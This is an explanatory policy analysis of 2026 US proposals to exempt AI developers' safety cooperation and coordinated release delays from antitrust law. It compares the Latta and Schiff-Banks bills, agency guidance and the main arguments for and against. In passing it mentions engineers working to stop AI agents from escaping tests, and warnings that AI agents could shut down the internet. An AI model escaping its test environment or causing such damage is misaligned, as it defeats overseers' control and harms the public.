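Under Latta's amendment, the Attorney General or the FTC may seek an injunction after determining that the companies are not acting in good faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An agreement to withhold products is almost by definition an anticompetitive act, so the scope of the second ground depends largely on the word "unreasonably", which the amendment does not explain.

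The agency's decision could also affect private lawsuits, because Latta provides that nothing in his section creates an exemption from the antitrust laws if either agency makes such a determination. Read literally, this would let an agency remove the companies' defense to private claims for treble damages without proving anything to a court. The amendment does not provide for a hearing, and it is unclear whether the companies would lose protection for what they had already done. Developers would have good reason to worry, since the Trump administration has dismissed their request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and officials who hold that view might readily call a delay unreasonable.

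Schiff and Banks give this power only to the Attorney General, who can overcome the exemption and obtain an injunction if the companies fail to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that the delay is reasonably likely to increase covered AI risks overall. The latter could happen if American developers paused while a less careful Chinese developer took the lead. A court would find such a forecast hard to assess, but both sides could present evidence. The companies would keep their defense against damages for the period before the injunction.

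These grounds do not include harm to competition. If developers have a genuine safety purpose and their pause does not increase the risks, the Attorney General cannot stop it, even if it costs customers billions of dollars. That result is remarkable in an antitrust statute and follows from a deliberate choice to put safety first. Congress could make the same choice and still allow a court to end a pause that has outlasted the danger.

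### Could members use the exemption against a competitor?

Both proposals ban boycotts and market allocation in the information provision, but the delay provision has no list of prohibited conduct. The drafters may have left out a ban on price-fixing because courts treat an agreement to supply less much like price-fixing, so the ban might have cancelled the permission to delay. That does not explain why they also left out bans on boycotts and market allocation.

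A market allocation agreement could easily be mistaken for a safety measure. For example, one developer might promise not to train models for biology, and another might promise not to train models for cybersecurity. Each promise would limit the development of AI and might reduce a covered risk, but together they would also leave each developer with one fewer competitor in the field it kept.

The delay provision has a second gap, because it covers limits on "artificial intelligence", not just on the companies' own models. Suppose an outsider is training a powerful model that the consortium's five members consider dangerous. The members that sell cloud computing agree not to rent any to the outsider, which limits the training and development of AI. If they notify the government and can prove that their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk, the Schiff-Banks bill could protect them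 from damages for driving a competitor out of the market.

The outsider would reply that "delaying" a release naturally means delaying one's own, that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and that companies seldom have pure motives for destroying a rival. The members would answer that the drafters banned boycotts in one provision and not in the next, and that courts usually treat such a difference as intentional. The outsider has the better argument about what Congress would probably want, but the members' reading of the text is plausible. The members would have a weaker case under Latta's amendment, because refusing to supply computing power is not an exchange of information or assistance.

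Congress could close both gaps with a short amendment that limits the delay provision to the parties' own models and applies the ban on boycotts and market allocation to it. It might want to exempt one kind of joint refusal from that ban. For instance, if a Chinese company used thousands of false accounts to copy American models, the developers might need to agree to cut those accounts off.

### How the conditions compare

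The table sets the two AI proposals beside the 2015 Act and the three older statutes.

| Law or proposal | Strength of protection | Approval or notice | What the public learns | Officials at meetings | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-venture law | Rule of reason; actual damages if the venture files | Notice, only for the limit on damages | Members' names and general plans | No | None |
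| Standards law | The same, for the organization only | Notice, only for the limit on damages | The organization's name and general plans | No | None |
| Section 708 | Complete antitrust defense | Approval | Notice of meetings and the Attorney General's finding | Yes | None for the section; five years for each agreement, unless renewed |
| 2015 cybersecurity Act | Exemption | Neither | Nothing | No | December 11, 2026, unless renewed |
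| Latta's amendment | Complete antitrust defense, but an agency may be able to remove it | Notice of a delay to the Attorney General and FTC | Nothing | No | None |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Complete antitrust defense, except against some government injunctions | Notice of a delay to the head of the Antitrust Division | Nothing | No | None |

The AI proposals combine a level of protection close to section 708's with light conditions closer to those of the 2015 Act. Light conditions make sense for exchanging threat information, because companies that warn one another about an attack rarely hurt their customers, and a slow procedure would make the warnings too late. An agreement to withhold products is much more likely to cause harm. Congress has allowed such agreements under section 708 only if a government official attends the meetings and the government can end the agreement at any time.

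There is also no expiry date. Nobody knows which AI dangers will matter in 2035, and an expiry date would make Congress review how companies have used the law. The risk is that Congress fails to renew it in time, as has happened twice with the cybersecurity exemption. Congress could limit the harm from a lapse by letting a delay already under way keep its protection until the delay ends.

### Felstead's alternative

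In March 2026, three months before Latta's amendment, Felstead suggested two ways for Congress to protect AI safety cooperation. One was an exemption modeled on the 2015 Act, which is roughly what the two proposals offer. The other was to amend the research-venture law, which does not cover agreements that restrict members' own products.

One proposal would let a research venture restrict output if the restriction is "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation" and goes through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could limit this permission to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model or a dangerous capability that appears unexpectedly.

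Under such a law, the five developers might agree in advance that if a test shows that a model can break into hospital computers, they will all hold back comparable models for 60 days. They would notify the Justice Department and the FTC when they sign the agreement, and the government would publish a general description of it. The pause would start as soon as a model failed the test, because the paperwork would already be complete. It would end after 60 days unless the reviewer allowed more time. Congress would have to decide who conducts the review and how long a restriction may last in total.

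This version would give the public more information than the AI proposals and make it harder for a short pause to become permanent. It would also protect the developers much less. They could follow every step of the process and still lose under the rule of reason, because the court would count the delay against them and, following *Professional Engineers*, ignore the hospitals. They would then owe the customers' actual loss plus interest, whereas the Schiff-Banks bill would let them pay nothing.

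Congress could fix this by instructing courts to weigh the reduction in risk as well. Without that instruction, the amendment would lower the damages for an illegal pause but do little to make the pause legal. It would still be more lenient than the AI proposals toward a developer with mixed motives. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, a developer that failed to prove its purpose would owe three times the loss, while under the amended research-venture law it would owe only the loss and interest.

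### What has happened in Congress?

Congress passes a defense policy bill nearly every year, so lawmakers often try to attach proposals to it that might not pass by themselves. Latta offered his amendment on June 18, while the House was preparing its bill for fiscal year 2027. The amendment would have gone in the same title of the bill as the renewal of the 2015 Act. The House passed the bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, as Riley reported in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. It is unclear whether the House voted on Latta's amendment.

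Schiff and Banks introduced their bill, S. 5105, the following day, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). They also submitted an amendment, number 6561 in the Congressional Record, to the Senate's version of the defense bill, possibly as another attempt to pass the same exemption.

On July 14, supporters of the Senate's defense bill failed to get the 60 votes needed to begin debate; the vote was 50 to 46. MeriTalk reports that Democrats opposed starting debate partly because of President Trump's military actions involving Iran and partly because of the bill's cost.

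Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The headline says only that they "sought" to add it, which suggests that it did not survive later negotiations. The Senate had not begun to debate the bill when the article appeared in September, so the exemption had not passed there. By September, Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown had drawn much more attention to the idea, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies were questioning it.

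The House and Senate had not agreed on a final defense bill by early December, so it was undecided whether the law for fiscal 2027 would include an AI exemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 1 that lawmakers were still circulating new language for the bill, mainly on sales of advanced chips to China. Congress also had not settled how much to spend on defense, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Defense Daily quoted Senator Tim Kaine, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, telling reporters that he expected the policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time".

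If the final bill leaves the exemption out and Congress does not pass S. 5105 separately, both proposals will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Schiff would be in the majority party and Latta and Banks in the minority.

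## Is a new exemption needed, or would agency guidance be enough?

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would probably be enough for joint testing and for sharing technical information about dangers, because existing law already seems to allow both. It would not be enough for an agreement to delay AI releases, because even if the agencies promised not to challenge the delay, customers and states could still sue, and a court could find it illegal.

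### What the companies asked for

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver for "safety conversations" in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that he proposed three steps. In the first, developers give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, much like the access employees have. A developer can do that alone, without antitrust risk. Amodei asked for the waiver because he also wanted competitors to coordinate a slower pace. The Indian Express reports that he warned AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months and cause billions of dollars in damage.

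OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call to slow down, but its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to hold safety talks. Lehane said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety.

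The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was defending the current talks and Amodei wanted to go beyond them. Amodei's word "conversations" understates his request. The protection needed depends on the topic, ranging from little for engineers discussing how to stop an AI agent from escaping a test to a great deal for executives discussing how long to hold back their next models. In October, Koenig reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

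In 2023, Anthropic asked a federal agency only for guidance on what "current antitrust laws" permit, which is less than it asks for now. *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2026), from a nonprofit that favors free markets, quotes that request.

### The argument for a statute

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest argument for legislation. The argument depends on three claims: the law is unclear, company lawyers therefore forbid useful cooperation, and guidance cannot solve the problem because only a statute binds private plaintiffs and the states. The article discloses that its writers had developed their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill.

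#### Is the law unclear?

Whether cooperation is legal often depends on the facts of each project, so a developer's lawyers cannot give researchers a simple rule. Just Security argues that busy researchers may drop an idea rather than wait for a long legal review, and that start-ups have even less time for one.

The law is clearer for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Several American developers have accused Chinese companies of using deceptive accounts to distill their models. These developers could share information about suspicious accounts, the networks they use and their patterns of behavior. They could also share hashed prompts, which are prompts converted into codes that another company can match without reading the original. None of this information would reveal prices or launch dates, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition.

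Limits on access to new models are riskier. Just Security points out that if several American companies have comparable models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them. The companies would therefore have to restrict early access together. They might also want to give the government more time to examine models before release. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review, and officials reportedly considered 90 days. A developer willing to wait 90 days might not if its competitors could release two months earlier.

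The main problem with agreements like these is that they may be illegal. Agency guidance can correct companies' misunderstandings of the law, but it cannot make an illegal agreement legal.

#### Do lawyers forbid useful cooperation?

Much of the evidence that antitrust concerns prevent cooperation between AI developers comes from unnamed sources. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Readers cannot tell how many employees said this, which companies they worked for or what their lawyers had rejected. Some may have been repeating what their managers told them, and it is more comfortable to cite a legal obstacle than to admit not wanting to help a rival.

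The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, which described developers' legal teams as "risk-averse" and unlikely to allow much communication between ordinary employees. This prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't document what the legal teams did.

The best evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation is public testimony from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. He said its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. But they would also profit from stopping Chinese rivals from copying their models this way, so legal caution probably explains their silence better than a lack of interest does. His testimony is weaker evidence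 about tests for dangerous capabilities, because companies might prefer to keep those tests private anyway.

Recent cooperation suggests that lawyers are not always so strict. In April 2026, Anthropic let Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others use a preview of its Mythos model to find weaknesses in software. CEI cites a warning that this coalition risks violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, but the companies went ahead. Their lawyers may have found this arrangement easier to approve than joint testing, because Anthropic was giving others access to a product and its partners did not have to reveal their own unreleased models.

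Developers also have reasons other than antitrust risk to avoid working together. An article in Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. A company might refuse to show a rival its next model because it wants to protect its trade secrets, and an antitrust exemption would not change that.

The claim could be true even though the public evidence for it is weak. Companies seldom publish their legal advice, and a project that a lawyer rejects over the phone may leave no written record. Congress passed the research-venture law in 1984 on equally weak evidence.

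#### Does only a statute bind private plaintiffs and states?

Agency guidance describes how federal officials intend to use their own powers. According to Mondaq, courts may find it persuasive in private and state cases, but they do not have to follow it.

State attorneys general may take a stricter view than the Justice Department. In comments on possible new federal guidance, they rejected bright-line safe harbors for sharing information and asked for a review of all the circumstances, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A state could therefore challenge an exchange that the Justice Department had approved.

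The lack of protection matters more for some activities than for others. If developers exchange a list of suspicious accounts, their customers have no obvious loss to sue over, but an agreement to delay their models might cause losses to thousands of businesses.

Just Security also cites cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued a statement to reassure them, but Congress still passed an exemption the next year, which suggests lawmakers thought the statement was not enough. The article gives no figures on whether companies shared more after either one. It also acknowledges that the 2015 Act may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allowed. An exemption for delays would change what the law allows, so the cybersecurity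 precedent provides much less support for one.

### The argument against an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", business slang for protecting a company from competition. He argued that the companies were asking for both regulations that would keep newcomers out and permission to cooperate with one another. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

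His argument is strongest against a system that both restricts who can develop advanced AI and lets the approved companies agree on how fast to work. It is weaker against an exemption alone, because if five developers paused, competitors not held back by regulation would have time to catch up.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". He competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the outcome. But his concern is realistic, because leading manufacturers used safety standards against smaller competitors in both *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*. Just Security answers that the Schiff-Banks bill would protect small developers too. Small developers could use it for their own agreements, but it would not give them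 a say in an agreement among the largest companies.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the harshest accusation. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described their request as an electoral psychological operation and a pretext for building a cartel. The article gives no evidence that these were the companies' motives.

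Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former deputy head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks the companies want an exemption because they do not want to slow down alone while their rivals continue at full speed. That is sensible for a company that fears its own technology, but members of a price-fixing cartel are in much the same position, because each will hold back only if the others do. To tell a safety agreement from a cartel, officials therefore have to look at what danger triggers the agreement, what it restricts and when it ends, not just whether the companies need one another's promises.

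Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". The threat of liability may well make developers more careful, but it is less useful against a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay, because the victims could not recover their full losses.

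Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division at the same time, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also suggested that existing law can accommodate it. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said in mid-September that nobody had asked for one.

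Officials under both a Democratic president (Khan and Kanter) and a Republican one (Ferguson and Woodward) have said the law leaves room for safety cooperation. Developers can therefore be fairly confident that the federal government will not challenge ordinary joint testing, but they should not assume that the same officials would accept a pause.

Antitrust specialists outside government mostly share the critics' doubts. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One worried that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

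The same expert cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that courts and agencies should not balance safety against harm to competition. That is a good argument against guidance meant to permit a pause. It also supports the case for a statute, because only Congress could tell courts to weigh safety.

### Could the law already allow a delay?

Some agreements to delay might be lawful under the ancillary restraints doctrine. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Courts judge it under the rule of reason.

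One health care staffing company promised not to recruit another's employees while the two worked together to staff hospitals. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that a federal appeals court treated this promise as an ancillary restraint in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare*. Without the joint work, an agreement between competitors not to recruit each other's staff could be illegal per se.

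The doctrine gives companies a more favorable test, but they can still lose. American Airlines and JetBlue coordinated many of their flights in a joint venture called the Northeast Alliance. A federal appeals court ruled for the government under the rule of reason because the alliance reduced the number of flights. The airlines lacked reliable evidence for the benefits they claimed, and they could have achieved those benefits with fewer restrictions.

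David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argued on LinkedIn that the doctrine protects agreements to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Clubic, he reasoned that such agreements increase output and promote competition. He presumably meant that a catastrophe would destroy more business than a delay would postpone. For instance, if an AI system shut down the internet for a week, almost every company would sell less.

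This defense is better than the engineers' in *Professional Engineers* because it presents safety as a benefit to the market, which courts can consider. But the developers would need evidence that their delay had made a catastrophe less likely, and that would be hard to find for an event that had never happened.

The companies would also have to show that the delay was secondary to another project. An agreement whose main purpose is to slow the industry down would probably fail this test. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have trapped themselves by the way they describe their plans. He says they could have emphasized joint work on safety procedures and presented slower releases as a consequence.

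Describing the same agreement differently would not protect it from an antitrust challenge, but a different agreement might survive one. Suppose the five developers test one another's unreleased models for 30 days, and each promises not to release its model until the test is over. That promise is tied to the test and ends with it, unlike a promise to stop for six months whatever the tests show. A customer could still argue that the shorter promise was unnecessary because each developer could have decided for itself whether to wait for the results.

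### When a safety agreement makes products worse

Alford warns of the opposite danger. If developers agreed not to adopt certain safety measures, they could be accused of manipulating quality, which means agreeing with competitors not to improve their products.

European carmakers did something similar with diesel engines. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group cooperated legally on technology that reduces harmful emissions. They then agreed not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, even though they had the technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about a billion dollars in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

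A safety consortium could make the same mistake. If its standard required ten tests and the members promised not to run an eleventh, the standard would set a maximum level of safety instead of a minimum. The members can avoid this by leaving everyone free to run more tests and advertise better results. The case also shows why Congress should not exempt an agreement merely because the companies call it cooperation on safety.

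### What the 2014 cybersecurity statement covers

In an April 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The statement is still in force, but it was not written for AI. CEI argues that it does not adequately cover attacks on the models themselves, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). CEI wants the agencies to update the statement and to protect cooperation on safety problems that involve no attacker, such as a model giving false answers.

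Updating the 2014 statement to cover AI would be fairly easy to justify, because a description of a jailbreak is as technical as one of a computer virus. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 approach does not settle whether competitors can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to Perfil, Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the statement for AI.

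### Could the consortium ask for a letter?

A company that is unsure about a planned activity can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advice in advisory opinions.

In 2020, for example, the department reviewed Avanci's platform for licensing many companies' 5G patents together. ICLE reports that the department found the platform "unlikely to harm competition", partly because patent owners could still license their patents separately.

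Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent cooperation. The delay is a serious problem for a consortium that has just discovered a dangerous flaw. It matters less for a regular testing program, because the members can describe their procedures and ask for a letter before the program begins. They could also submit rules for urgent messages, listing the technical details engineers may share and the business information they may not.

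A letter applies only to the plan the companies described, and the department can change its mind later. A letter would be more useful for testing than for a pause, which the department might well refuse to approve.

### The missing collaboration guidelines

For 24 years, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the agencies issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how officials assessed joint projects and described "safety zones" for projects they ordinarily would not challenge. One safety zone covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20 percent of any affected market. It did not apply to agreements that were illegal per se.

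The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, they said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions, relied partly on policy statements they had already withdrawn, used outdated methods of analysis and failed to address new technologies such as AI. They also worried about creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes.

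ICLE replies that the safety zones never changed the law. They only showed companies which projects the agencies were unlikely to challenge, and officials have to make such choices anyway because their resources are limited. This is a convincing defense of guidance, but it also confirms that guidance cannot protect a company from challenges by anyone other than the agencies.

In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, as saying that replacement guidelines were "key to promoting certainty". Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption but also supports clear guidance. ICLE quotes him as saying that businesses need "transparency and predictability from enforcers".

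The table compares what three organizations requested with what the imagined consortium needs. ITIF is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research organization.

| Organization | Safe harbors requested | Would they help five leading developers? |
|---|---|---|
| CEI | Cooperation on AI safety and security | Yes, for testing and technical information |
| ICLE | Collaborations with up to 20% of a market, or 25% for research | Probably not, because their combined share would be too high |
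| ICLE | Data sharing through an independent body, if the data is aggregated or anonymous, omits business plans and is open to others on fair terms | Sometimes, but a report on one model's flaw may be hard to make anonymous |
| ICLE | Technical information about cyber threats, whatever the companies' market share | Yes, for cyber threats |
| ITIF | Collaborations with up to 20% of a market | Probably not, for the same reason |
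| ITIF | Joint research that does not leave a monopoly or duopoly | Possibly, if enough comparable developers remain outside |
| ITIF | Information more than three months old, combined by a third party from at least five companies | Rarely, because safety warnings are urgent |

CEI's proposal fits the consortium best because it depends on the purpose of the cooperation rather than the companies' size. The companies whose models most need testing are also the largest, so a safe harbor with a market-share limit would leave them out. Such limits make sense for most industries, since small companies can do little harm by working together.

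None of these requests would protect an agreed delay. ICLE would exclude agreements that are illegal per se, and CEI endorses a list of exclusions that includes bare agreements on output. The list comes from Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. In his own comments, published by the Mercatus Center, he asked for rule-of-reason treatment and, where appropriate, safe harbors for technical standards and safety testing.

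### Has new guidance appeared?

As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines on collaboration. They were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they do not seem to have released an updated cybersecurity statement since Woodward's remarks in September.

On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors investigating wrongdoing will judge the internal controls of companies that develop or use advanced AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and mentions no safe harbor for cooperation between competitors.

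Developers meanwhile have to rely on mixed, informal signals about joint projects. In April, Assefi told Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions" but that his division was monitoring information sharing in the AI industry (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

### Would an exemption pass the Modernization Commission's tests?

Congress created the Antitrust Modernization Commission in 2002 to review the antitrust laws. In its 2007 report, the commission recommended that Congress grant exemptions rarely, and only if supporters make a clear case that the conduct exposes companies to antitrust liability and is necessary for a specific social goal that outweighs the benefits of competition. The commission also wanted supporters to show that an exemption was the least restrictive way to reach that goal.

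Joint testing and technical exchanges do poorly on the first point of the commission's test, because past and present officials say that the law already allows legitimate safety work, and private plaintiffs would have trouble proving a loss. The more supporters of a statute argue that this cooperation is already legal and that lawyers are too nervous, the less it qualifies for an exemption under that test. They can fairly reply that exempting harmless conduct would do little harm to consumers. Even so, the agencies should try guidance first, because it is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute.

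An agreed delay easily meets the first condition, since it could expose the developers to treble damages and perhaps prosecution. The second condition is much harder to meet. Preventing a catastrophe could certainly outweigh competition, but Congress would need to know why competitors had to make the agreement themselves. In some cases the developer of a dangerous model could wait alone, and in others the government could order every developer to wait, including those that refused to join the agreement. An exemption is easiest to justify when several developers are close to the same dangerous capability, none will wait alone, and the government cannot act in time.

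The commission recommended limits even for exemptions that pass these tests. It said Congress should consider weaker protection, such as replacing triple damages with actual damages, and should set an expiry date. It also said that before any renewal, the antitrust agencies should report on whether companies still need the exemption and how it affects consumers. The AI proposals of 2026 have no expiry date and do not require such a report.

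The commission also wanted Congress to build a full public record before it voted. For AI, the largest gap in that record is what company lawyers have forbidden. A congressional committee could ask the leading developers to describe specific safety projects they abandoned because of antitrust advice, hear the sensitive details in private and publish a summary. If most examples involved tests and technical warnings, guidance would probably solve the problem, but if they involved agreements to delay, Congress would have to decide whether to allow such agreements.
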